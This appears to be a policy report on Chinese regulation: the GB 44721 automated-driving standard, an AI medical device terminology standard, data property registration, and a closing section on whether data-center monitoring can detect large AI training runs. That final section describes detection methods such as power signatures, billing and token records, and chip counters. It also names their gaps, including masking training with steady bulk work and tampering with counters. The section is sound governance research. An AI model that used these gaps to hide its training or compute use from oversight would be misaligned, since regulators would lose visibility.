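The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global technical regulation on automated driving in June 2026, five weeks before China approved GB 44721. China co-led the work with the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan. The regulation, now GTR No. 26, requires manufacturers to manage safety over a vehicle's whole life and sets common criteria for validation, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* adds that the regulation covers safety documents, testing, monitoring after deployment and methods for auditing all of these.

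The Chinese standard has the same basic structure. MIIT says it includes all the core technical requirements of the UN text, and Sidley found that the consultation draft relied heavily on the UN's work in some respects. China's test for judging a driver, which uses a 30-second limit and two signs, also matches the older Regulation No. 157 and probably came from it.

The differences are mostly additions. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* lists more detailed distinctions between Levels 3 and 4, stronger duties to inform users, and test scenarios based on Chinese traffic. TEDA, a development zone in Tianjin, describes those scenarios as practical support for carrying out the UN regulation. That is plausible because the regulation has to work in very different countries and leaves much of the detail to each of them.

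Sun said the standard would help Chinese carmakers to export and help prepare for mutual recognition of technical approvals. The export benefit is more certain, because a company that has written a safety case for Chinese regulators can reuse much of it elsewhere. Mutual recognition is less certain because a global technical regulation is a model for national laws and doesn't make one country's approval valid in another. A separate instrument, UN Regulation No. 185, is part of a system in which countries recognize each other's approvals, but China has not joined that system. European carmakers face the same problem when they sell in China. SESEC expects the common basis to make compliance simpler for them, but warns that the local requirements and short timetable could raise their costs.

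In November, China joined the EU, the US and others in proposing at least two rounds of amendments to the UN text, with the last drafts due by January 2029. GB 44721 may therefore need revision soon after it begins to apply to older models.

### Criticism and replies

Sidley's main criticism is that the rules are vague. The consultation draft repeatedly used words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sufficient" without defining them, whereas US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective. Vague requirements matter more in China because the authorities must approve each model before it goes on sale, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. An official deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" has considerable discretion, and a company that is refused approval may find it hard to show that the decision was wrong.

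The draft's rules for Level 4, the most advanced systems it covered, were also shorter and more general than those for Level 3, even though a Level 4 car may have nobody at the wheel. Most of the draft's few numerical requirements applied to Level 3. One likely reason is that regulators could work from detailed UN rules for Level 3 lane keeping but had nothing similar for Level 4.

Comments by Yu Tao, a vice president of the carmaker XPeng, answer the first criticism, although Yu was responding to a different complaint. A claim spread widely in June that the draft would require lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, in every Level 4 car, which would have ruled out camera-only systems. Yu pointed out that the text never mentions lidar. It defines the level of safety a system has to reach and lets manufacturers decide how to reach it, as Ian reported. Cui Dongshu of the China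 Passenger Car Association also praised the standard for leaving the choice of sensors open.

This is a good defense of leaving the hardware open, but it doesn't answer Sidley's criticism. A rule can specify an exact result without prescribing a sensor. For example, it can require a car traveling at 60 kilometers per hour to stop for a cyclist crossing at 15. A better reply is that such numbers belong in the test standards, and that no list of scenarios could cover every situation a car will encounter. Sidley acknowledges that the UN and EU rules have largely the same weakness, and that the US has no national safety standard for automated vehicles.

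Cost is the other common complaint. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, expects higher spending on backup systems, more powerful chips and safety documents, but thinks the cost per car will fall as production grows. Internet Info Agency expects large manufacturers to absorb the cost and some smaller ones to go out of business. Gu Jianmin, China chief technology officer at the French parts supplier Valeo, also foresees "survival of the fittest" but welcomes it as pressure to improve. Momenta, which develops driving software, said the standard would raise the threshold for compliance and help the industry in the long term.

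Supporters also hope GB 44721 will end misleading advertising, but it can do so only in part because it doesn't apply to Level 2 cars. One abuse Internet Info Agency describes is the marketing of cars whose hardware supports only Level 2 as if they could do more. The rules for Level 2 cars and the law on false advertising will have to deal with that.

Much of the technical content was already in the voluntary 2024 standard, which covered normal driving, the fallback maneuver and interaction with the driver, as Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) shows. According to a list of changes from the Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research (2026), the new version adds chapters on checking the company's safety management and its safety file, as well as the appendices on Level 3 expressway driving and on Level 4. The greatest change is that manufacturers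 must now prove their compliance to an outside party.

### The AI medical device standard

The medical standard is a recommended standard titled "Artificial intelligence medical devices: quality requirements and evaluation: terminology". The August announcement, as carried by 第一财经, doesn't give the standard's number or list the terms. According to SAMR, the standard will provide a basis for product development, testing and quality control, and help build a system of national standards for AI medical devices.

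In 2022 the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, issued an industry standard, YY/T 1833.1, with nearly the same title as the new national standard. It defines the vocabulary for a series whose next parts cover data sets and data labeling. The national standard probably adopts most of its terms. Industry standards are meant for subjects that have no recommended national standard, so YY/T 1833.1 will probably lapse once the national standard takes effect.

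The NMPA is still writing industry standards for specific types of device. Its 2026 plan has 80 projects, some on AI and robotics, according to NSF's *China Regulatory Update* (2026). In January, the NMPA also approved two projects on brain-computer interfaces.

### How an AI medical device gets approved

China divides medical devices into three classes by risk. For Class I devices, makers only have to notify the authorities. Provincial regulators approve domestic Class II devices, and the NMPA approves those in Class III. Under the NMPA's 2021 guidance on classifying AI software, a program that helps doctors reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment generally belongs in Class III if its algorithm is new or not yet well proven. A program that only processes images or takes measurements usually belongs in Class II.

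For a Class III product, the company submits a description of the algorithm, information about the data used to train and test it, test reports and a clinical evaluation. The NMPA's review center examines the file, and inspectors check the company's quality system. If the product passes, the company receives a registration certificate valid for five years.

Much of that file consists of performance figures, which reviewers can interpret only if they know what each term means. For example, a program might look for nodules, small spots that may be cancer, in CT scans of the lungs. Its maker tests it on scans from 1,000 people. Three radiologists provide the reference answers, and a nodule counts if at least two of them see it. By that rule, 100 people have a total of 250 nodules. The program flags 95 of these people and finds 200 of the nodules. It also flags 90 of the 900 people who have none.

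The program's sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, is 95 percent if cases are counted by person and 80 percent if they are counted by nodule. Its false alarm rate is 10 percent if that means the share of healthy people it flags (90 of 900), but 49 percent if it means the share of its alerts that are wrong (90 of 185). A company could truthfully advertise 95 and 10 percent while a competitor with an identical program reported 80 and 49 percent.

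The reference answers matter just as much. Suppose the maker counts a nodule only if all three radiologists see it, which leaves 80 people with nodules, and the program flags 78 of them. Sensitivity per person rises to 97.5 percent although the program hasn't changed. The 20 borderline people now count as healthy, so the three the program missed are no longer counted as misses. The 17 it flagged become false alarms, which raises the false alarm rate from 10 to 11.6 percent.

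Terms for data can mislead too. Software engineers often use "validation data" to mean the examples they use to adjust a program during development, while many medical researchers use "validation" to mean the final, independent test. If a company reports results on data it used for adjustments and a reviewer mistakes them for final test results, the program will look better than it is. A shared definition of test data and shared rules for separating it from other data make this mistake less likely.

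A terminology standard can define sensitivity, but it doesn't specify whether 80 percent is enough, so a program that finds only half of all nodules can still comply. YY/T 1858, another industry standard from 2022, describes how to test the algorithms of lung-image software like the program in this example, but it doesn't set a minimum performance level either. The NMPA's reviewers still have to decide whether a product's benefits outweigh its errors for its intended use. A program that gives a radiologist a second opinion may be acceptable even if it misses more nodules than one that decides which scans no doctor will look at.

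## What registering data means

Chinese agencies use the word "registration" for several procedures that involve data. The table covers the four that are easiest to confuse.

| Procedure | Who registers what | With whom | Compulsory? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data registration | Government bodies, public institutions and licensed operators list public data and products made from it | A public institution at the provincial, local or national level | For some data | A code for looking up the entry |
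| Data property registration | A person, company or other organization records its rights in a set of data | One of three approved data exchanges | No | A certificate, normally valid for up to five years |
| Entry in company accounts | A company records data as an asset | Its own books | No | Higher reported assets |
| Registration of large handlers of personal information (draft) | A company registers itself | Probably the internet regulator | Yes, if adopted | Closer oversight of the company |

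China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026) reported in August that draft rules would require companies handling personal information on a large scale to register and set up an oversight committee. This registration would identify the company to a regulator but would not give it any rights in its data.

### The public data register

*公共数据资源登记管理暂行办法* (2025), the interim measures that govern the public register, took effect on 1 March 2025 and run for five years. Government bodies and public institutions must register any data they put under "authorized operation", in which a government body lets a chosen organization develop its data into products. The measures encourage, but don't require, these bodies to register their other data, operators to register their products, and utilities to register their data. For example, a city transport bureau that licenses its bus records to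 a mapping company has to register the records, but the company can choose whether to register the service it builds from them.

Each province has a registration platform that connects to the national one, and every entry gets a code in a single national format. Central ministries and centrally owned companies register with an institution that the NDA designates, and other bodies register locally.

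The institution checks the paperwork within 20 working days, publishes a summary for 10 more, and then issues the code. An entry normally lasts three years and can be renewed. The check is formal, so staff examine the documents but the applicant remains responsible for their truth. Deng Peng, a legal researcher at Wuhan University, argues in *公共数据资源登记的制度缺漏及因应* (2026) that formal checks can't control the real risks in the data. Deng proposes having commercial specialists carry out some substantive checks as well.

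郭 reported that the register had more than 300,000 entries in August 2026, covering all 97 major categories of industry. One data set and three products made from it could count as four entries, so the total doesn't measure the amount or quality of the data. Only 25 of the 31 provincial-level regions had actually begun authorized operation by that month. In the other six, most registration was presumably voluntary.

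Registering data also doesn't publish it. Governments release free data through separate open-data platforms, where researchers at Fudan University counted 478,205 data sets in 2025, according to USCC. Some public data is already used for AI. The transport ministry said at the NDA's August press conference that an AI agent built on road-network data had judged congestion during the Spring Festival travel season with more than 80 percent accuracy.

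### Data in company accounts

A company doesn't need an outside registrar to enter data in its accounts. Under the finance ministry's rules, data that it uses itself or licenses to others can be an intangible asset, and data that it intends to sell can be inventory. USCC explains that the initial value is the cost of producing the data. Suppose a company spends 2 million yuan collecting and cleaning a data set. Under international rules it would usually deduct the whole amount from that year's profit, but the Chinese rules let it record a 2-million-yuan asset, even if nobody wants the data.

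By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded data assets worth a total of 3.8 billion yuan, an average of about 28 million each. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had also recorded data assets. More than 300 of these were local state-owned companies, which had a motive to make their debts look smaller relative to their assets.

Two national standards on data assets took effect on 1 September 2026, as 中国网's *数据资产分类、登记有规可依 两项国家标准9月1日起施行* (2026) reported. Both cover companies' internal records and are probably voluntary.

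- **Classification and codes.** This standard divides data assets into structured data, such as tables with fixed columns; semi-structured data, such as logs with labeled fields; and unstructured data, such as text and images. Below these are 15 narrower types.
- **Registration guide.** This one describes who in an organization should record a data asset, what to record, and what to do when the asset changes or ceases to exist. It covers both the asset ledger, which lists what the organization has, and the accounting books, which give its value.

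Following the guide doesn't produce a certificate from an exchange, even though its title contains the word "registration". The procedures are connected in practice, because a company that wants to record data as an asset must convince its auditor that it controls the data, and a certificate can help.

### What data property registration covers

The NDA's trial guidelines of July 2026, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）*, avoid the question of who owns data. They divide data property into three rights:

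- the right to hold data
- the right to use it, for example by analyzing it or making new data from it
- the right to supply it to others, whether by sale, license, investment or as security for a loan (usually translated as the right to "operate" data)

CCTV gave the example of a carmaker that has all three rights in its own production records. If the carmaker lets a bank use the records to assess its credit, the bank gains a right to use them. If it authorizes a broker to sell the records, the broker gains a right to supply them. Applicants can register any or all of the three rights, and several parties can have the same right in the same data.

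Individuals and most kinds of organization can apply to register data. Government bodies are the main exception, because data they collect in their official duties can't be registered as property. Products developed from that data under authorized operation can be registered once they are in the public register. Utilities can generally register data from their services.

A company needs at least 100 million yuan in paid-up capital, two years' experience with data services and a team of full-time examiners to become a registration body. The exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have done so. Each can accept applications from anywhere in the country but cannot register its own data with itself.

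An exchange must refuse to register data if:

- registration could harm national security, the public interest or someone's lawful rights
- the data came from an unlawful source
- there is an unresolved dispute over who has rights in it
- the applicant hid facts or submitted false documents
- another law forbids registration

### Following one data set through the steps

A hypothetical logistics company in Chongqing has 800 trucks with sensors that record each truck's position, speed and hard braking. The company combines these readings with the province-level government's records of accidents and roadworks to produce an hourly table of speeds and hazards for each stretch of road. A real cross-border trucking platform in Sichuan similarly combines more than 30 sets of public data, including customs and weather data, with orders and vehicle monitoring data, according to 证券时报's *国家数据局：公共数据资源登记超30万项，“跑起来”示范场景累计达150个*.

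The logistics company would go through seven steps:

1. **Application.** The company sends an exchange a form, proof of identity, a sample of the data and evidence of how it obtained them. The name has to include the period, region, industry, content and type of data, such as "2024–2026 Chongqing road freight speed and hazard data set". The form also asks about restrictions, such as whether the data may leave China.
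2. **Acceptance.** Within three working days, the exchange accepts the application or lists everything that is missing.
3. **Examination.** Examiners check the description, the source and the claim to each right. They have ten working days and can take ten more if the data set is very large or its sources are complicated.
4. **Public notice.** The national system displays the applicant's details, the name and summary of the data, and any restrictions for five working days. The data itself is not published.
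5. **Objections.** Anyone who objects must give reasons and supporting material. The exchange then has ten working days to investigate.
6. **Evidence storage.** The exchange stores the details in the national system in a form that can't be altered, which completes the registration. The company can add a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, to help prove later which version it registered.
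7. **Certificate.** The exchange issues a stamped certificate with a national number.

If nothing is missing and nobody objects, registration should take no more than about 18 working days. But several other parties could dispute the company's rights.

The truck maker may receive the sensor readings on its own servers and consider them its data. Under the guidelines, a company that lets someone else collect data it helped to generate can obtain a copy and register rights in it, so both the truck maker and the logistics company might hold certificates. If the purchase contract forbids the logistics company to sell the readings, it shouldn't get the right to supply them. If the truck maker argues that the logistics company has no rights in the readings, the exchange may have to refuse registration until they settle the dispute. A contractor that only processes the readings for the logistics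 company can't register them unless the law or its contract provides otherwise.

The company can't register a plain copy of the government records, so its table has to count as "derived data". That requires a right to use the originals, a real change in content, form or structure, and a significant increase in value. Adding a column of accidents to the sensor readings might not be enough, but calculating a hazard score for each kilometer from both sources probably would be. The guidelines don't give a numerical test, so examiners have to judge whether a table qualifies.

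The company's original application counts as *initial* registration, one of five types. Once it has the certificate, it can use the other four. *Transfer* applies when the company gives up a right completely to a buyer, and *change* corrects or updates details such as its address or the period that the data covers. The company can apply for *renewal* in the last six months before the certificate expires. *Cancellation* ends the entry, for example after the company destroys the data or loses a dispute.

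The company might then use the data as security for a loan. A Chongqing logistics company did something similar in October 2026, when a local bank lent it 1.05 million yuan against its data assets, as 华龙网 (2026) reported in *重庆市首单数据资产质押绿色贷款成功落地*. The central bank's local branch and a district finance office guided the bank, so the loan isn't clear evidence that banks would lend against data without official encouragement.

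### Scraped text, personal data and training sets

AI developers collect much of their text from the web with automated programs. The guidelines allow a company to register the rights to hold and use this data if the data was public and the program didn't break into a system, disrupt a service, defeat effective technical protection or harm anyone's lawful rights. To register the right to supply a product made from the data, the company must also show that the product doesn't substantially replace what the source offers.

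Suppose a company scrapes ten million news articles. A searchable copy would compete with the newspapers' own archives, so the company shouldn't be able to register a right to sell it. A table of word frequencies would be fine. A cleaned collection of articles for training language models is harder to judge, because readers wouldn't use it in place of a newspaper, but AI developers might buy it instead of a license from the newspaper. A registration certificate also doesn't remove any copyright restrictions.

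Personal data needs additional permission, and examiners have to check that it complies with the personal information law. In *数据产权登记制度的体系化构建* (2025), a review of the legal debate, Wuhan University law professor Zhang Suhua explains that a company generally needs a person's consent to process their data and further consent to pass it to someone else. The person also keeps the right to obtain a copy. In the logistics example, removing the drivers' names from the raw readings might not be enough, since a truck that stops on the same street every night can reveal where its driver lives. The hourly averages for each road are much safer to sell.

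Training sets with many sources are the hardest to examine. If several companies combine their data without agreeing on rights, each can register the right to hold and use the combined set, but needs the others' consent to register the right to supply it. If twelve hospitals pooled medical images this way, any one of them could prevent the others from registering a right to sell the set.

A training set with more sources is also more likely to include one with faulty paperwork. If a set has 200 sources, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of having sound paperwork, the chance that all 200 do is only about 13 percent (0.99^200). An examiner who could check at most ten sources a day would need 20 working days to check them all, and a web collection can draw on millions of sites. Data that a company has collected itself is much easier to register.

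The register is unlikely to show the government what large language models are trained on. Developers don't have to apply to register data, and those that apply submit a description and a sample. State bodies can consult and copy these files where the law allows, but the guidelines don't require applicants to hand over the complete data set.

### The case for registration

Supporters say registration reduces distrust between buyers and sellers. The NDA told China Economic Net, for its report *一张数据凭证，背后有何资产红利？* (2026), that sellers fear losing control of their data, while buyers fear being held liable for data that someone else obtained illegally. Buyers also want to inspect data before they pay, but may no longer need to buy it once they have seen it.

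A certificate could let buyers check a seller's rights without seeing all the data. If 20 buyers each paid a lawyer 30,000 yuan to check the same data set, they would spend 600,000 yuan in total. If one examination cost 50,000 yuan and they all trusted it, registration would save 550,000 yuan. To secure this saving, the guidelines instruct companies that provide data trading services to accept certificates and not to repeat the examination or charge for it again without good reason.

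A common system should also help because local ones had multiplied. Zhang describes a platform in Hubei that issued four kinds of certificate, including separate ones for data property and data assets. Luan Jie, who heads the NDA's policy and planning department, told Science and Technology Daily that the national system was a response to such schemes, which overlapped, used different standards and had little mutual recognition.

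Luan Mingyue, general manager of the Beijing exchange, argues in *以全国统一的数据产权登记体系 有效推进数据产权制度落地见效* (2026) that certificates make sellers' products more competitive and ease buyers' worries about compliance. That is plausible, but the exchange has an interest in the system because it handles applications and also runs a marketplace that benefits from having more data to sell. The guidelines forbid activities that compromise an exchange's impartiality, but they don't require exchanges to separate the two businesses.

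The larger gap in the argument is that registration doesn't show that a data set is good. According to USCC, data sets on local exchanges are often of poor quality or duplicate one another. Examiners check that a data set has a clear and accurate description, but this doesn't establish that the data is complete or useful. The guidelines encourage exchanges to link registration with assessments of quality and value, but a certificate alone includes neither assessment.

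### A right or a piece of evidence

The guidelines treat a certificate mainly as evidence. It can support a sale, an entry in accounts, a loan or a claim in a dispute, and help a company qualify for government support. The guidelines also say that nobody has property rights in unlawfully obtained data, so a certificate issued for such data by mistake would not create any.

Chinese jurists disagree about how much further registration should go. One group in Zhang's review argues that only a statute can create a property right, so registration can merely declare a claim. The national legislature's September 2023 plan put data ownership in its third category, for subjects that need more study before legislation. Other jurists think registration should also confirm rights, because companies already control and sell data, and unclear rights hold back trade. Some would require registration before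 the right takes legal effect.

Zhang takes a middle position, treating registration as helpful proof of a right but not its only basis. Bao Xiaoli of the Beijing Institute of Technology reaches a similar conclusion in *数据产权登记制度的体系构建* (2025). Bao proposes that initial registration create a presumption that the applicant holds the right, and that registering a transfer let the new holder assert the right against third parties.

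The difference would matter in court if, for example, a rival copied the logistics company's table. If the certificate is ordinary evidence, the court would weigh it along with the contracts and sensor records. Under Bao's proposal, the court would assume that the company has the right unless the rival proves otherwise. Either way, the company would still need a legal basis for stopping the rival, such as the law against unfair competition. China IP Law Update's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026) noted that the April draft didn't propose any new right of enforcement.

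USCC is more skeptical. It argues that China's policy avoids settling who owns data, which benefits whoever collects the data over the people whose activities generate it. It says the policy also leaves collectors unsure whether their business will remain lawful in the long term. The commission compares this to urban land in China, which the state owns and others pay to use. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because two companies can hold certificates for the same data but can't build on the same plot.

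This is less of a problem for an AI developer that buys training data, since it mainly needs to know that the seller is allowed to sell it. A bank has more reason to worry, because if the truck maker can sell the same readings, the logistics company's copy may sell for very little when the bank tries to recover its loan. Data also loses value with age. Zhang cites research putting the loss at up to 98 percent for data more than a year old, although a certificate can last five years.

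### Whether examiners can check where data came from

The property guidelines require a "reasonable and prudent" examination, which goes further than the formal check for public data. Examiners can ask for more documents, contact other people with an interest in the data, and stop the process if they can't verify a claim.

In *数据产权登记的功能定位、模式选择与制度完善* (2024), Shao Honghong, a legal scholar at Tsinghua University, treats registration as a signal from seller to buyer, like a diploma an applicant shows an employer. The signal is useful only if sellers of bad data find it harder to obtain, and Shao argues that a formal check is too easy to pass. Shao recommends substantive review by outside specialists, who would be liable for fraud.

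The new system adopts part of this approach. An exchange is legally responsible for the accuracy of its results, can lose its approval for serious failures, and must compensate people it harms through violations such as deliberate or grossly negligent registration. The Shenzhen exchange used outside reviewers before the new system began. According to Zhang, applicants made their own case, a law firm reviewed it, and the exchange then examined the case and the review.

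Even so, examiners mostly see documents and a sample. A data file usually doesn't contain reliable proof of its origin, so examiners could miss a forged consent form or a concealed source. People's Daily reported in October that examiners still needed more detailed criteria for scraped and derived data, and that few people had both the legal and technical knowledge needed. So examination will probably catch careless applicants more often than determined frauds.

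### Demand since September

The national system opened on 11 September 2026 with 56 certificates on public notice, and the exchanges began to issue them later that month. More than 15 of the certificates were for data for AI applications, 吴 and 刘 (2026) reported in *56家企业和机构获得我国首批数据产权“身份证”*. JD, the e-commerce company, registered data for training robots. It plans to use the data for its own models and later share some with other companies and universities. Shenzhen Airlines registered aircraft maintenance records and hopes to use them to develop a fault-prediction service for other airlines and airports.

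These examples show interest from large organizations, but they describe plans rather than sales. On 20 November, China Economic Net still gave no total beyond the first 56 certificates. The numbering system allows each exchange to issue up to 9,999 a month. Two months is too short to judge demand, and the exchanges may have issued more since. But People's Daily found that some companies doubted the certificates' legal effect and worried about cost and security.

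Most data trading still takes place outside the official exchanges. USCC puts the Chinese data market at more than 200 billion yuan a year, compared with a few billion at the largest established exchanges. It estimates that about 20 percent of transactions went through official exchanges or were registered with them in 2024, up from under 5 percent in 2021. Large technology companies often prefer to keep their data to themselves because it gives them an advantage over competitors, and a registration certificate doesn't remove that incentive.

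Finance is the use officials mention most often after trading. By May 2026, Chinese institutions had issued 20 billion yuan of securities described as backed by data assets, but in most cases repayment depended on other income. Regulators stopped approving new issues in June, partly because local government companies were using them to get around debt limits. According to people in the industry, the underlying data was unlikely to earn much money, and clearer rights would not have changed that.

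## What the monitoring can and cannot reveal about AI development

The data register is unlikely to show what developers train large language models on, but data centers also hold evidence of training. Tens of thousands of AI chips and the electricity they use are harder to hide than a copied data set or program. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how governments and other institutions can manage AI's risks, have therefore looked to data centers as a way to find out who is building the most powerful models.

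### Why researchers want to count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) presents the best-known version of the argument that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Large clusters are hard to conceal, and their owners can refuse access to them. Regulators can measure computing power in standard units, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

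The paper described how governments could use this to find out who is developing advanced AI, direct computing power toward some projects rather than others, and stop projects that break the rules. In China, monitoring is relevant mainly to the first use, and dispatch to the second.

Sastry and colleagues also noted that the location and ownership of chips reveal little about their use, because most developers rent chips from cloud companies. They added that better algorithms reduce the computing power a given model needs, and that some small, specialized models could be dangerous without needing a large cluster.

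Later research has concentrated on how to check what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. For these, inspectors have to confirm that developers describe their declared work truthfully and rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. Cloud companies' billing records are available today, but the tools most useful for verifying a treaty, such as tamper-resistant counters inside chips, are among the least developed.

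### Four levels of knowledge

A government could know how much computing capacity exists, how busy it is, who uses it and what they use it for. Each requires different records, so a government can know one without knowing the next.

| Question | Records that answer it | What is publicly documented in China |
|---|---|---|
| How much capacity exists? | Chip numbers, types and rated speeds | Both national platforms collect capacity figures; the NDA's covered 59 percent of the total in July 2026 |
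| How busy is it? | Load on the chips over time | The NDA has real-time data on "operating status", but no published national rate of chip use comes from either platform |
| Who uses it? | Customer names, contracts and bills | Xiamen's city platform collects these; no known national platform does |
| What do they use it for? | Records of jobs, software and models | Xiamen asks for a code for the intended application; MIIT's planned nodes would collect some data on applications |

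It is unclear whether the monitoring shows how busy the data centers are. The real-time database that Gao Wen of the Pengcheng Laboratory described in July could record the load on every chip, or only whether each center is online. Reported "utilization" may also refer to the share of racks in use, as it does in an official glossary from Beijing's city government.

Customers are visible mainly on local platforms like Xiamen's, and there is no evidence that the city sends their names to the central government. The list of business users registered with MIIT's marketplace doesn't reliably show who the customers are, because a company can register without renting anything, and one that rents directly from a data center doesn't need to register.

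MIIT's plan for its interconnection nodes comes closer than any other national document to covering what the computing is used for, because the nodes would monitor applications as well as machines. The plan describes this as monitoring of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". Here it almost certainly means security, since the plan refers to the secure running of computing services, and another part of each node scans for software vulnerabilities and protects networks and data. The plan doesn't specify what a node would collect about an application, so it is unclear whether the monitoring could reveal that a customer was training a model.

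### A training run in the readings

A hypothetical training run shows how much difference the missing records make. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations on a cluster with a capacity of 100,000 PFLOPS, or 10^20 operations per second. The chips deliver 40 percent of their rated speed. The run takes:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If each chip is rated at 1 PFLOPS, the cluster has 100,000 chips. It makes up about 4 percent of China's intelligent computing power as of the end of July. A platform that collected capacity and utilization would show a very large data center that was busy for a month.

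A company that serves a popular chatbot could match the training run in number of chips, average load and even total operations, and so produce the same readings. If its model uses 200 billion operations per token, 10^26 operations are enough for 500 trillion tokens. Chinese models processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, so this is less than four days of the whole country's use. One large company could plausibly process that many in a month.

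Hourly readings might help distinguish training from serving chatbot users, because people use chatbots less at night, while a training run continues around the clock. But a company can fill the quiet hours with other work, such as processing documents in bulk, which makes the load almost as steady as in training. The readings also can't distinguish one customer with 100,000 chips from 100 customers with 1,000 chips each.

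Capacity figures are more useful for ruling data centers out. A center with 1,000 PFLOPS would need almost eight years for the same run at the same efficiency, so a regulator interested only in runs of this size could ignore it unless it was working with other centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar filter, in which inspectors confirm the number and type of chips at a site and exclude sites that couldn't carry out a large training run.

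The filter works only for data centers that the government has counted. About one million PFLOPS of national capacity was outside the NDA's platform at the end of July, ten times the capacity of the cluster in the example. The published figures don't show whether that capacity is spread over many small sites or includes several large clusters.

### Records that would tell training from serving

Electricity readings could distinguish AI training from serving users if they were frequent enough. During training, chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Serving users produces a more irregular pattern because requests constantly arrive and finish. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting the training cycle in a whole facility's power use. On simulated data,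 the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators weren't trying to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the method found only about a third of the runs. Guangxi's draft specification sets a rate of one reading a minute for the load on AI chips, which is 120 times too slow. A monthly electricity bill would be useless for this purpose.

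Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated power data, not measurements from a real facility with many chips. The method detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. It also examines five-minute periods, and there are 288 of these in a day, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a facility that did no training. A regulator would have to combine results from many periods before accusing anyone.

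Cloud companies already have some records that are easier to interpret. Their billing systems track which customer used which chips and for how long, and how the chips were connected. In the example, the bill would show one customer using about 69 million chip-hours on a single connected cluster. A chatbot company could have a similar bill, but it should also have token counts that account for the work. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that major providers count the tokens in each request, including those a model uses for reasoning. If the company in the example claimed it had spent the month serving users, its records should contain roughly 500 trillion tokens. A much smaller number would mean the chips had been used for something else.

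Software can also classify jobs from the chips' activity and network traffic. Ansari cites a classifier that recognized AI training correctly 95 percent of the time across ten types of model, though the operators were cooperating. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that many proposals for regulating computing power depend on such a classifier, often implicitly. If officials can't distinguish training a model from serving users, they can't enforce a rule that restricts large training runs but allows companies to serve users.

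Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and someone who controls the machine's software can interfere with them. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

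Collecting more records can face legal and commercial obstacles. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes objections that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules, and doubts that large-scale monitoring of what customers do would be legally and commercially workable. These obstacles are probably smaller in China, where the law gives the state broad access to companies' data. But even a complete record of a training run wouldn't show whether the resulting model was dangerous, so someone would have to test it.

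### What the EU and the US ask for

The EU has clearer public rules on reporting than China, but they mostly concern energy. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. The first reports were due in September 2024 and the second in May 2025. Operators report how much electricity, water and renewable energy they use, how much heat they reuse, and some figures on server capacity, storage and data traffic. The EU publishes totals and averages rather than figures for individual sites.

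These reports give officials some information about capacity but none about who the customers are or what they use it for. An annual report would also arrive long after a 29-day training run had finished. Uptime says the EU's energy rules are similar to China's in some respects, but that central control of the economy lets China go further.

The EU regulates large training runs separately, through its AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations have had additional duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. The cluster in the example would reach that threshold in less than three days. The developer, not the data center, has to report this, and Ansari found no independent technical way to check the developer's figure.

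US authorities have collected less about data centers' energy use. The Energy Information Administration's annual survey of electricity sales has broad customer categories, such as commercial and industrial, but none for data centers. In a December 2024 report to Congress, a national laboratory estimated that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. It had to base this estimate largely on equipment shipments and assumptions about how the machines run.

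For a time, the US had a reporting rule aimed more directly at AI. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, as well as training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, the same capacity as in the example, with fast connections between the machines. The order also called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which would have given the government some knowledge of users. The order was revoked in January 2025.

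China's automatic readings are more frequent than the EU's annual reports, and they cover computing capacity that the US doesn't routinely count. But the EU's AI Act and the former US order both set a threshold for training runs, and the Chinese monitoring systems have no known equivalent. As far as the public documents show, a Chinese data center could complete the run in the example without triggering a special report to either platform.

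### Could the platforms support AI safety?

No known Chinese document or official statement links either platform to AI safety. 林 says MIIT's platform is meant to support policymaking, industry supervision and innovation, and to put existing computing resources to better use. "Industry supervision" could in theory include the safety of AI models, but the accounts of the platform don't suggest that it does.

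In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had begun to build safety tests for AI models, separate from the data center monitoring. The tests cover problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Testers can run them without knowing anything about the data center where the developer trained the model.

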